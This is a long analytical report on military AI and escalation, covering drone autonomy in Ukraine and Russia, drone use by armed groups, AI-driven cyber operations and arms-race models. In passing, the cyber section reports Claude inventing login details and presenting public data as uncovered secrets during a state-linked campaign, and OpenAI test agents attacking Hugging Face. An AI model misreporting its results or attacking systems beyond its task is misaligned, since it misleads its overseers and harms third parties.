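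A US Army report, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, calls Iran's retaliatory barrage in the war's opening hours the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. On 1 March, one drone killed six American reservists in Kuwait. But Iran was responding to strikes on more than 1,000 targets, and there is no sign that it would have held back if the school had survived. By 10 March, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and missile attacks by 90%, according to US figures. American forces had been bombing the launch sites, however, so the fall is weak evidence of what Iran's leaders wanted.

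Software may have mattered more before the first missile was launched. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and an army that can prepare target lists in minutes can organise such an attack more easily. This fits the argument that speed gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. However, the officials said the rush came from the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault, and that staff used Maven to keep up.

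The war in Gaza is better evidence that automation can make a war more intense. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that "target expansion, not refinement" is the purpose of systems like Lavender. If Lavender allowed the Israeli army to bomb many more people than its analysts could have found, it contributed to escalation. That escalation would have been deliberate, since the army reportedly gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists and tolerated high civilian casualties. To measure Lavender's contribution, researchers would need to know how many people the army would have bombed using lists made by hand. Hamas had no comparable system to respond to Lavender, so the war provides little evidence about the risk of a flash war.

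The three people killed in Zaporizhzhia were among thousands of Ukrainian civilians who have died in Russian air attacks. A government can react to the use of automation in an attack only if it knows about it, and from the ground this drone looked much like any other. Details about its Nvidia computer became public seven weeks after the attack.

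## The spread of drone autonomy to smaller states and armed groups

Software that steers a drone after its radio link fails has spread quickly through the Ukrainian and Russian armed forces since 2024. Cheap armed drones have spread much further, to hundreds of armed groups around the world, but there is very little evidence that these groups' drones use AI.

Writers on the spread of military AI often blur the differences between cheap drones, drones with AI guidance and autonomous weapons. A hobby quadcopter carrying a grenade is a cheap drone. If a pilot picks out a truck and software flies the drone the rest of the way, the drone has AI guidance. If the software picks the truck, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The 2022 Brookings commentary *Cascading chaos* argues that armed groups already have AI-enabled battlefield technology, and cites 440 cases of these groups using drones. But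 it also says that drones were already spreading "and did not need AI", so the 440 cases are evidence only about cheap drones.

### Steering without a radio link

Many Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. Jammers can drown out the radio signals that carry the video and the pilot's commands, often just before the drone reaches its target.

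With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards a target and locks the software on to it. The onboard computer then searches each new camera image for the same object and steers towards it. If the target is a truck and it drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left. Once the software has locked on, jamming the link between pilot and drone no longer stops the attack. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares the camera's images with examples that people loaded earlier, but does not understand the situation as an operator would.

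Jammers also block satellite navigation, which causes trouble earlier in a long flight. Some drones then navigate by matching camera images to stored satellite images, according to the Ukrainian ministry in Euromaidan Press. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can recognise a crossroads and keep flying until it regains the satellite signal. Drones that navigate this way can still rely entirely on a person to choose the target.

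CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that the distance at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone flies the last 300 metres in 11 seconds and the last kilometre in 36 seconds. A pilot who loses the link at the start of that kilometre can't cancel the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target.

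### What the software costs and how often it hits

The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* puts the price of a guidance module from The Fourth Law at $50 to $100. Steckler reports a price of $300 for the company's modules, perhaps because the two sources describe different versions.

Steckler cites hit rates from the CSIS report of 10–20% without the software and 70–80% with it. These figures are based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the software, and they count any strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit. The report also says that the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but its own ranges imply a factor of 3.5 to 8.

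Even if these figures are much too optimistic, the software is probably worth buying. If a drone costs $700 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $4,700 in drones. A $300 module would lower the cost per hit if it raised the hit rate above about 21%.

Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology programme, have since run a more controlled test. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the target at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

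A drone that hits 75% of the time would pass this test about 84% of the time (3 × 0.75² − 2 × 0.75³), compared with 6% for a drone that hits 15% of the time, so the result fits the CSIS range. But the published rules mention no jamming or decoys, and apparently nobody was shooting at the drones. The result is therefore better evidence that the software can follow a moving vehicle than that it will do so 75% of the time at the front.

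### How many drones have it

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to CSIS. The CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). No published count shows whether Ukraine met that goal.

By September 2026, more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones, and the armed forces were using more than 70 AI systems to hit targets, according to LB.ua, which cites Ukraine's Ministry of Defense. The ministry also says that AI-guided hits have risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. It gives no starting number, so the total number of hits is unclear.

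Most of these systems still need a person to choose the target. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes Ukrainian military AI as mainly human-in-the-loop, and the ministry says a human decides when to use it. But Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises New York Times reporting. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomy did not yet exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, so its researchers either did not know about these attacks or did not count them.

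### How quickly Russia caught up

Russia has used its V2U attack drone in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That was about a year or less after Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones, and the V2U is probably more autonomous than most of those. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) judges it "likely" that Russia has used a fully autonomous system in combat. The V2Us that Ukrainian specialists examined lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, but had a computer powerful enough to recognise targets. In flight, V2Us appeared to choose targets independently and coordinate using visual markings.

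Tests of AI guidance on a cheaper drone, the Molniya, began only in May 2026, 15 months after the V2U's first use. Civilian engineers and volunteers had developed the Molniya, the type of drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, in garages, and the Russian state paid for mass production after it had worked in battle.

Russia may not have copied any Ukrainian code to do this. CSIS says that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and that Ukraine encrypts its onboard software to make it harder to copy. But encryption can't stop a rival from writing its own software to do the same job. Ukrainian engineers saved time by building on open-source computer-vision tools, which Russian engineers can also use. Bondar finds that Russia similarly adapts foreign open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen, for government and military use, although these are mostly language models and probably don't steer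 drones.

The hardware is easy to obtain too. US companies made 57% of the processors that Bondar's study identified among the AI-related components in Russian uncrewed systems. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, to four families of Russian weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* reports that the United States restricts exports of the powerful chips that developers use to train AI models, but not of small computers that run finished models. Tom's Hardware found a German shop selling a Jetson module for €685.

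A lead of about a year can still matter a great deal in a war, especially to a country that might otherwise lose, but it has to be renewed. Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse recognition software. Russia's unencrypted code probably helped Ukraine decide what to disguise. Russian engineers can retrain the software on pictures of the disguised tanks, and the defenders will then have to try something else.

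### What Ukraine has gained

Ukraine is the strongest example of a weaker state using drone autonomy against a larger one, but few other small states could do the same. Ukraine has a large drone industry and rich allies. The Pentagon is paying for 33,000 AI strike kits for Ukrainian drones, according to Euromaidan Press, citing the Financial Times. One of Ukraine's most heavily used AI drones, the Hornet, comes from an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Ukraine obtained the kits and the Hornet through purchase and sponsorship, so they don't show that a small state could reach the same position by copying such systems.

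The software has probably helped Ukraine most by increasing the damage it can do to Russia. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, and that the Hornet's range exceeds 200 kilometres. A single defence source said that most of the strikes used AI guidance. A Russian security source told the news agency Tass that most of Ukraine's drones follow pre-programmed routes, which would not require AI. The sources could both be right if the software takes over only near the target. Neither source said how many Hornets hit a target.

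There is less evidence that autonomous drones can capture territory. In spring 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without Ukrainian infantry. The Decoder points out that people had remotely controlled the robots in a similar attack in December 2024. One position is also a small gain on such a long front.

The software also has not deterred Russia, which has continued the war and adopted AI guidance itself. Only about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine built in 2024 had AI guidance, so nearly everything its drones had achieved by then came from skilled pilots flying cheap drones.

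AI guidance could help Ukraine with its shortage of soldiers. CSIS says people can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day, while soldiers told Steckler that a new pilot needs three months. The estimates probably differ because the CSIS figure covers only the autonomous mode, while the soldiers' figure includes flying, tactics and radio work.

The larger side also benefits from these changes. Russia plans to produce 130,000 large uncrewed aircraft a year and expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030. American companies are also learning from Ukraine's experience. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that one of them, Enabled Intelligence, will use the footage to train AI drones. Steckler described a lack of battlefield data as an obstacle even for rich armies. Ukraine's recordings should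 reduce that obstacle, at least for similar wars.

Cheap drones have helped Ukraine defend itself, a benefit that tends to be missed in the debate about autonomous attack. P1-Sun interceptor drones shot down more than 3,000 Russian Shahed-type drones in the first months of 2026, according to a defence ministry adviser quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). Ukrainian interceptors cost up to about $3,000 each on average. Each successful interception costs more than that because some interceptors miss, though the adviser did not say how many. Using air-defence missiles instead would cost far more.

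### Rebels and jihadists in the Sahel

Armed groups in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, show that a group can do a lot with drones that have no known AI guidance. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analyses 245 drone incidents there and in neighbouring countries between September 2023 and July 2026. The "AI" in the title refers to the researchers' own simulation of attacks and defences.

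The most advanced of these groups is the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist movement in northern Mali. In June 2025, it attacked a Russian convoy with an FPV drone carrying a rocket-propelled grenade warhead. An FPV drone costs several hundred dollars, and the warheads are common in the region, so the group obtained a weapon against armoured vehicles without buying an expensive missile.

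In March 2026, the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Eighteen pilots flew the drones. News reports called the attack a swarm, but Lyammouri and Milnes note that it would not meet NATO's definition, which requires the drones to act autonomously and communicate in flight. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, and satellite images from the next day showed no major damage.

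Using Ukrainian training data, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that training for the attack took about 8,600 hours, or nearly 480 per pilot, and used up about 180 practice drones. Terminal guidance could save a group like this much of that time, but it would do less to ease the shortage of drones, which the researchers think is now the main limit. They say the groups would need an industry or a state sponsor to overcome the shortage, and have neither.

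The groups have shown little sign of wanting the software. Terminal guidance is most useful against jamming, and defenders tried to counter the drones in only ten of the 245 incidents. In April 2026, two FLA drones reached a Malian army position at Aguelhok despite reported jamming. They probably trailed fibre-optic cables, which carry the pilot's commands without radio, though Lyammouri and Milnes do not rule out other methods. Like AI guidance, a cable lets a drone reach its target despite jamming, and it keeps the pilot in control until impact.

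It is hard to tell how much the drones contributed to the groups' gains. Later that month, the FLA and the jihadist group JNIM relied on ground fighters to seize parts of the city of Kidal, and temporarily captured a control station for the Malian army's Turkish-made drones. The FLA's published video shows only four drone strikes in the city. Lyammouri and Milnes see this as a sign that the group was short of drones and pilots, but it may also have chosen not to publish all its footage.

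### Other groups and their suppliers

| Group | What it has done with drones | Where it got the means |
|---|---|---|
| JNIM, Sahel | The most strikes in the region, increasingly by dropping homemade bombs | Commercial quadcopters; no state sponsor |
| Islamic State West Africa Province | Attacks on Nigerian and Cameroonian forces | No state sponsor |
| Al-Shabaab and Islamic State Somalia | Still developing their capacity | Help from the Houthis |
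| Houthis, Yemen | Attacks on ships, Israel and Gulf states | Iranian designs and parts, with local assembly |
| Hezbollah, Lebanon | Coordinated attacks on Israel | Largely Iran |
| Rapid Support Forces, Sudan | Long-range strikes on cities held by the army | Sudan's government accuses the United Arab Emirates, which denies it |
| Opposition forces, Myanmar | Large coordinated attacks on the army | Mostly commercial parts and local workshops |
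| Jalisco cartel, Mexico | Surveillance and attacks on rivals by a dedicated unit | Probably commercial purchase |

The information on the Somali groups comes from ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, and the information on the cartel comes from Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025). Neither reports AI guidance, and there is no well-documented case of any group in the table using AI guidance or an autonomous weapon. This is only weak evidence that they have none, because nobody regularly takes apart the remains of quadcopters in Michoacán or Borno and publishes the findings, as Ukrainian specialists do with Russian drones.

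The Houthis have probably gained the most. When they began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, with missiles as well as drones, many shipping companies rerouted their vessels around southern Africa. Merchant ships are large and slow and usually broadcast their positions, so the attackers had little need for recognition software. Hezbollah gained less, since its drones and much larger stock of rockets did not deter Israel from invading southern Lebanon in 2024.

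States have also responded with the same weapons. Myanmar's army bought drones and jammers after the opposition used drones to take ground from it, and it retook several towns in 2025. In Mali, the Russian troops who support the government now reportedly fly their own FPV attack drones. In the simulation by Lyammouri and Milnes, a well-integrated defence stopped about 90% of ordinary drones but only 51% of those with fibre-optic cables. If Sahelian governments bought such defences, armed groups would have a stronger reason to seek cables or AI software.

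### What the datasets count

The conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to December 2025 (*What's driving conflict today*, 2025). Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential.

ACLED's own figures suggest that the growth may have slowed. If 58 groups were new in 2025, the other 411 started earlier, an average of about 103 a year over the previous four years. Some of the 411 may have started before the five-year period, and ACLED published the count before the end of the year, but neither seems likely to make the growth exponential. The total is also cumulative, so it can't fall even if groups give up drones or cease to exist.

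Counts of attacks depend heavily on the counting rules. ACLED (2026) records all air and drone strikes by the same actors in the same place on the same day as one event. The 25 drones at Gao would therefore count as one event, as would a single quadcopter with a grenade. If attackers use drones during a gun battle, ACLED records the whole battle as an armed clash. It does not systematically record the type of drone, so its figures can't show how many attacks involved AI.

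The Guardian reports that ACLED counted 38 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the country's defence ministry counted 61 and 333. Attacks roughly quadrupled by ACLED's count and rose more than fivefold by the ministry's. The ministry's total for 2025 was more than twice ACLED's.

African totals are even harder to compare. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 attacks across the continent in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. Lyammouri and Milnes' 245 incidents average about 86 a year in just seven countries. Sometimes it is unclear whether an attack involved armed drones. After Islamic State fighters stormed the airport in Niger's capital in January 2026, some reports said they had delivered explosives by drone, while others mentioned only mortars and grenades (Serwat, 2026, *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever*).

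These counts measure who uses drones, not who is gaining power. ACLED also found that government forces took part in 74% of violent events in 2025, the highest share in its six years of global data. That does not mean governments were winning, but it does not support the idea that armed groups are displacing states.

### Crises over who sent the drone

The wider spread of drones could also cause crises between states if a government blames another state for an armed group's attack. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit oil installations in Saudi Arabia. The Houthis claimed the attack, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. The United States sent more troops to the region, but neither it nor Saudi Arabia openly bombed Iran in response.

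In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan. The United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, including sites used by Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but did not attack Iran itself. In May 2025, after drones struck Port Sudan, Sudan's government cut diplomatic relations with the United Arab Emirates, which it accused of supplying the drones to the Rapid Support Forces.

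Drones have therefore contributed to crises between states, and the American strikes were a clear escalation. In each case, however, the dispute over sponsorship began before the attack, and the group could have done similar damage with missiles or rockets. The crises did not depend on AI guidance, so they provide little evidence about the effects of software. They do support the claim that cheap weapons give armed groups and their sponsors more ways to start a confrontation.

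AI guidance could make such attacks harder to trace, because a drone without a radio link gives off no signal that could lead investigators to its pilot. An Nvidia Jetson computer found in the wreckage might also reveal little about who sent the drone, unless the sender had left the code unencrypted. Nvidia says that many resellers sell used Jetsons and that it can't track them after they are sold. It remains unclear how Russia obtained its own, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones*.

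## Cyber operations, where the weapon is only software

A cyber operation uses software to spy on, alter or disable someone else's computers. The attacker has no drone to buy, and can copy the whole weapon and send it to another continent in a fraction of a second. Cyber operations are therefore the clearest test of the claims about speed and spread.

The test is imperfect. An attacker who copies a tool still needs a target with a weakness it can exploit, and weaknesses differ from one network to the next and disappear when the owner repairs them. Commands travel almost instantly, but finding a way in first can take hours or months.

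### Longer tasks and faster attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how much hacking work these models can do on their own. It uses the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends, but it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

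AISI is cautious about these figures. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test could no longer measure those models well. AISI estimated the human time for most tasks instead of measuring it. It also limited how much text a model could process, which lowers the scores. When Lyptus Research raised a similar limit fivefold in a separate study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Lyptus put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

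A model might need one hour or twenty for a task that takes an expert twelve, so a longer time horizon doesn't mean a faster attack. The trend shows that attackers need fewer skilled people, which matters more for the claim about spread than for the one about speed.

Running times are better evidence about speed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

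Fifteen hours is far too slow for a flash war, and it would give a security team time to notice the attack. The simulated network had automatic protection but no such team, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside than AISI intended. Real attacks can be faster. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the FBI says intruders using an AI tool have in some cases gone from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Staff on duty might respond to such an attack in time, but a company that reads its security alerts the next morning would be too late.

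Only the last step of a cyberattack is nearly instant. An attacker who already controls part of a power company's network may be able to cut off power in seconds. Two states could therefore fight something like a flash war over computer networks, but only if each had already broken into the other's systems and let software decide when to use that access.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

The most capable models in AISI's tests have always been closed models, which users can access only through the developer. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short tasks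 and nearly 7 months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The size of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that July, also completed it, but only once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. The lag was therefore three months if measured by first success, but longer if measured by reliability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, also measured whether the model could exploit 41 known flaws in browser software.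 Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

For a small state or armed group, the value of an older model depends on how quickly its targets improve their security. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, and a network's owner starts looking for that flaw the day the model is released. The table shows how many months an attacker would have before the owner finished the repairs.

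| Time the owner needs | Attacker with the new model | Attacker 4 months behind | Attacker 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 12 | 8 | 5 |

An owner who makes repairs quickly shuts out attackers who have older models. A hospital or water company that takes a year to replace old equipment gets much less protection from the attackers' lag. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models as capable as Astra to appear during 2027 and advises organisations to make repairs within hours rather than days.

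A security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each, which most armed groups could afford.

Once a group has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor its use or take it back. Running the model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that an attempted attack on a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

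### A model is not a way in

The best-known case of a state-linked group using AI in this way comes from Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

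The attackers broke into only a few of their targets. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered, so somebody had to check its results. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces needed to verify its account, and some doubted that the AI had done so much alone. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and that the company can catch people who misuse it. Even if the report is accurate, it describes a group backed by a large power, so it's weak evidence about what a small state could do.

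ARTEX, the tool in the FBI's warning, is better evidence about spread. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 to help security teams test their own networks, but attackers were using it by August. The tool divides an attack into tasks and passes them to language models, which can be closed or open-weight. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remain available, according to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*. By late November, one security company had counted more than 130 variants, and Microsoft had seen Chinese and North Korean state groups using the tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

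The tool reached a poor, heavily sanctioned state and a South Korean criminal gang within months. It spread much faster than drone guidance did, and its users did not need factories or new units. But it also reached China, which can afford to develop its own.

ARTEX helps most against organisations with poor security. The US cyber agency CISA says that tools of this kind let attackers work faster and attack more targets, but don't give them new techniques (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). In October, a Chinese-aligned group used ARTEX to try to break into the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. A security company found that the group had compromised at least 162 of them, or about 7%. That success rate is good for a spy who will accept any target, but poor for a government that needs to disable one particular air-defence network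 on a particular night.

A well-defended military network may have no direct connection to the internet, may use equipment absent from public training data, and probably has people watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the cyber security centre warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that a model could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. A weaker actor with a copied model can therefore expect to do more damage to a rival's businesses than to its armed forces.

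### Finding out who did it

A government has to work out who was responsible for a cyber attack before it can retaliate. AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked the AI company Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI did not conclude that the agents were probably its own until July 20.

A similar delay between rival states would be more dangerous, partly because a government might honestly deny an attack its own software had carried out. OpenAI could search its own records, but a state in a crisis would be unlikely to open its military systems to an enemy's investigators. The victim would have to decide whether to believe the denial while its networks were still failing. If it had already authorized software to retaliate against the most likely suspect, the software would do so days before the evidence arrived.

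Attribution took longer after an attack on French shops. On 11 October 2026, hackers overrode refrigerator temperature controls at hundreds of sites overnight, spoiling food and starting at least 15 fires. France publicly blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards 29 days later. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that investigators relied on the computers the hackers had used, similarities with earlier intrusions, and traces of Farsi. The Pentagon had still not said by early November whether similar incidents in August at shops on US military bases were cyber attacks, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

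Shared AI tools could make this work harder. If Chinese spies, North Korean spies and a criminal gang all use ARTEX, finding it on a network doesn't reveal who put it there. Microsoft also found that ARTEX users can change the network details that defenders look for.

A delay in identifying the attacker can also prevent escalation, because it gives the government a reason to wait, and anger may fade in the meantime. This is more likely after an attack on supermarkets in peacetime than after one on missile-warning computers in a crisis, when leaders may feel they have to act on a guess about who was responsible.

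### Would a cyber attack lead to a military response?

So far, cyber attacks have rarely led to military retaliation. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider tested one possible reason with a survey experiment. A *firebreak* here is a boundary between kinds of weapon that helps stop a conflict from spreading from one kind to another. Americans in the survey were less willing to support retaliation with force for cyber attacks than for other attacks, even when they judged the damage to be comparable.

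*Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* concludes from decades of research that digital conflict in the real world also typically does not lead to escalation. In one exception, in May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. France responded to the refrigerator attack by summoning Iran's ambassador and threatening sanctions, although its foreign minister called the attack unprecedented in scale and aggression.

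This record may partly reflect the attackers' caution. Most operations have involved spying, propaganda or limited disruption, and states may have chosen them because they expected no military response. We can't infer from these operations how a government would react if an attack killed hundreds of hospital patients. Kreps and Schneider's experiment avoids this problem by comparing attacks with similar effects, but members of the public answering a survey are under less pressure than a president.

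Automation could also produce far more attacks. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of provoking a military response (an invented figure), the chance of at least one response would be about 10% after 100 attacks and 63% after 1,000. The real risks would not be independent, since governments might get used to repeated attacks or lose patience with them. But even if each attack were very unlikely to provoke a military response, a crisis would still be possible if weaker actors could launch thousands.

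The evidence is thinnest for nuclear crises. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* reports that no two nuclear-armed peers have yet used cyber operations against each other in a militarised crisis. Researchers must therefore extrapolate from other cyber operations, according to an interview in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026).

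Nuclear crises may be different. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. It might mistake spying for sabotage, as in Johnson's example of an intrusion into a shared command network, or find malware in its nuclear systems that had spread there by accident from conventional ones. It might also blame a rival for a third party's operation, which becomes an easier mistake to make as more groups acquire the same tools. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) argues that the differences between cyber capabilities and other weapons create new ways for a crisis between the United States and China to become a conventional war.

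*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied cyber threats to nuclear command in a wargame with 580 players. Fear of cyber weaknesses in their own nuclear command did not give players an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but players who knew their command was vulnerable were sometimes tempted to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. The researchers were more worried about players who had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command, because confidence in it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

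## Arms races and attempts to limit military AI

A government that fears a rival's military software can build its own or try to negotiate limits with the rival. Many governments are doing both. Building is easier because it doesn't require anyone else's consent.

Software makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's military capabilities. In the late 1950s, American politicians feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, US intelligence, helped by satellite photographs, had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the fear faded. Satellites cannot settle a similar argument about software, because two drones that look the same may run very different programs, and an overnight update could turn a weapon that waits for approval into one that does not. Military planners therefore have to guess, and most would rather overestimate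 a rival than underestimate it.

Copying has a more mixed effect. Suppose better guidance software is worth $100 million a month to the only side that has it. The lead is worth $1.2 billion if the rival needs a year to match the software, but only $400 million if the rival can copy it in four months. Easy copying reduces the reward for research, but it also gives the inventor a reason to field the software quickly, perhaps with less testing, and to start on the next version at once.

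### When both sides automate

The table gives invented payoffs for two equally strong rivals, A and B. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation. But if B holds back, A does better by automating (a payoff of 4 instead of 3), and if B automates, A still does better by automating (2 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both automate and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

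The result changes if automation is unreliable enough to harm its owner, as when Patriot's errors killed British and American airmen. The next table reduces A's payoff by the average loss from such accidents whenever A automates.

| Harm to the owner | A's payoffs if B restrains | A's payoffs if B automates | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Restrain 3, automate 4 | Restrain 0, automate 2 | Both automate |
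| 1.5 | Restrain 3, automate 2.5 | Restrain 0, automate 0.5 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 2.5 | Restrain 3, automate 1.5 | Restrain 0, automate −0.5 | Both restrain |

In the middle case, A should choose restraint if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that B will automate. With a harm of 1.2, that threshold falls to 20%. An agreement could work well here, because neither side wants to break it while the other keeps it. However, each side has to be fairly sure of what the other is doing, which is difficult with software.

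If better testing cuts the harm from 1.5 to 0.5 in this model, each weapon has fewer accidents, but both governments are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Governments also act on the harm they expect, so an overconfident government may automate when it should not. The model counts only harm to the weapon's owner, so a weapon that mostly endangers foreign civilians gives its owner much less reason for restraint.

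The model assumes that both governments would prefer a world without the weapons. But a country that is short of soldiers might want to automate regardless of what its enemy does, and then the two governments would have no shared interest in an agreement. Real governments also decide separately which systems to automate, rather than making a single choice. The United States, for example, automates missile defence on ships but has promised not to automate nuclear launch.

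### Is it an arms race?

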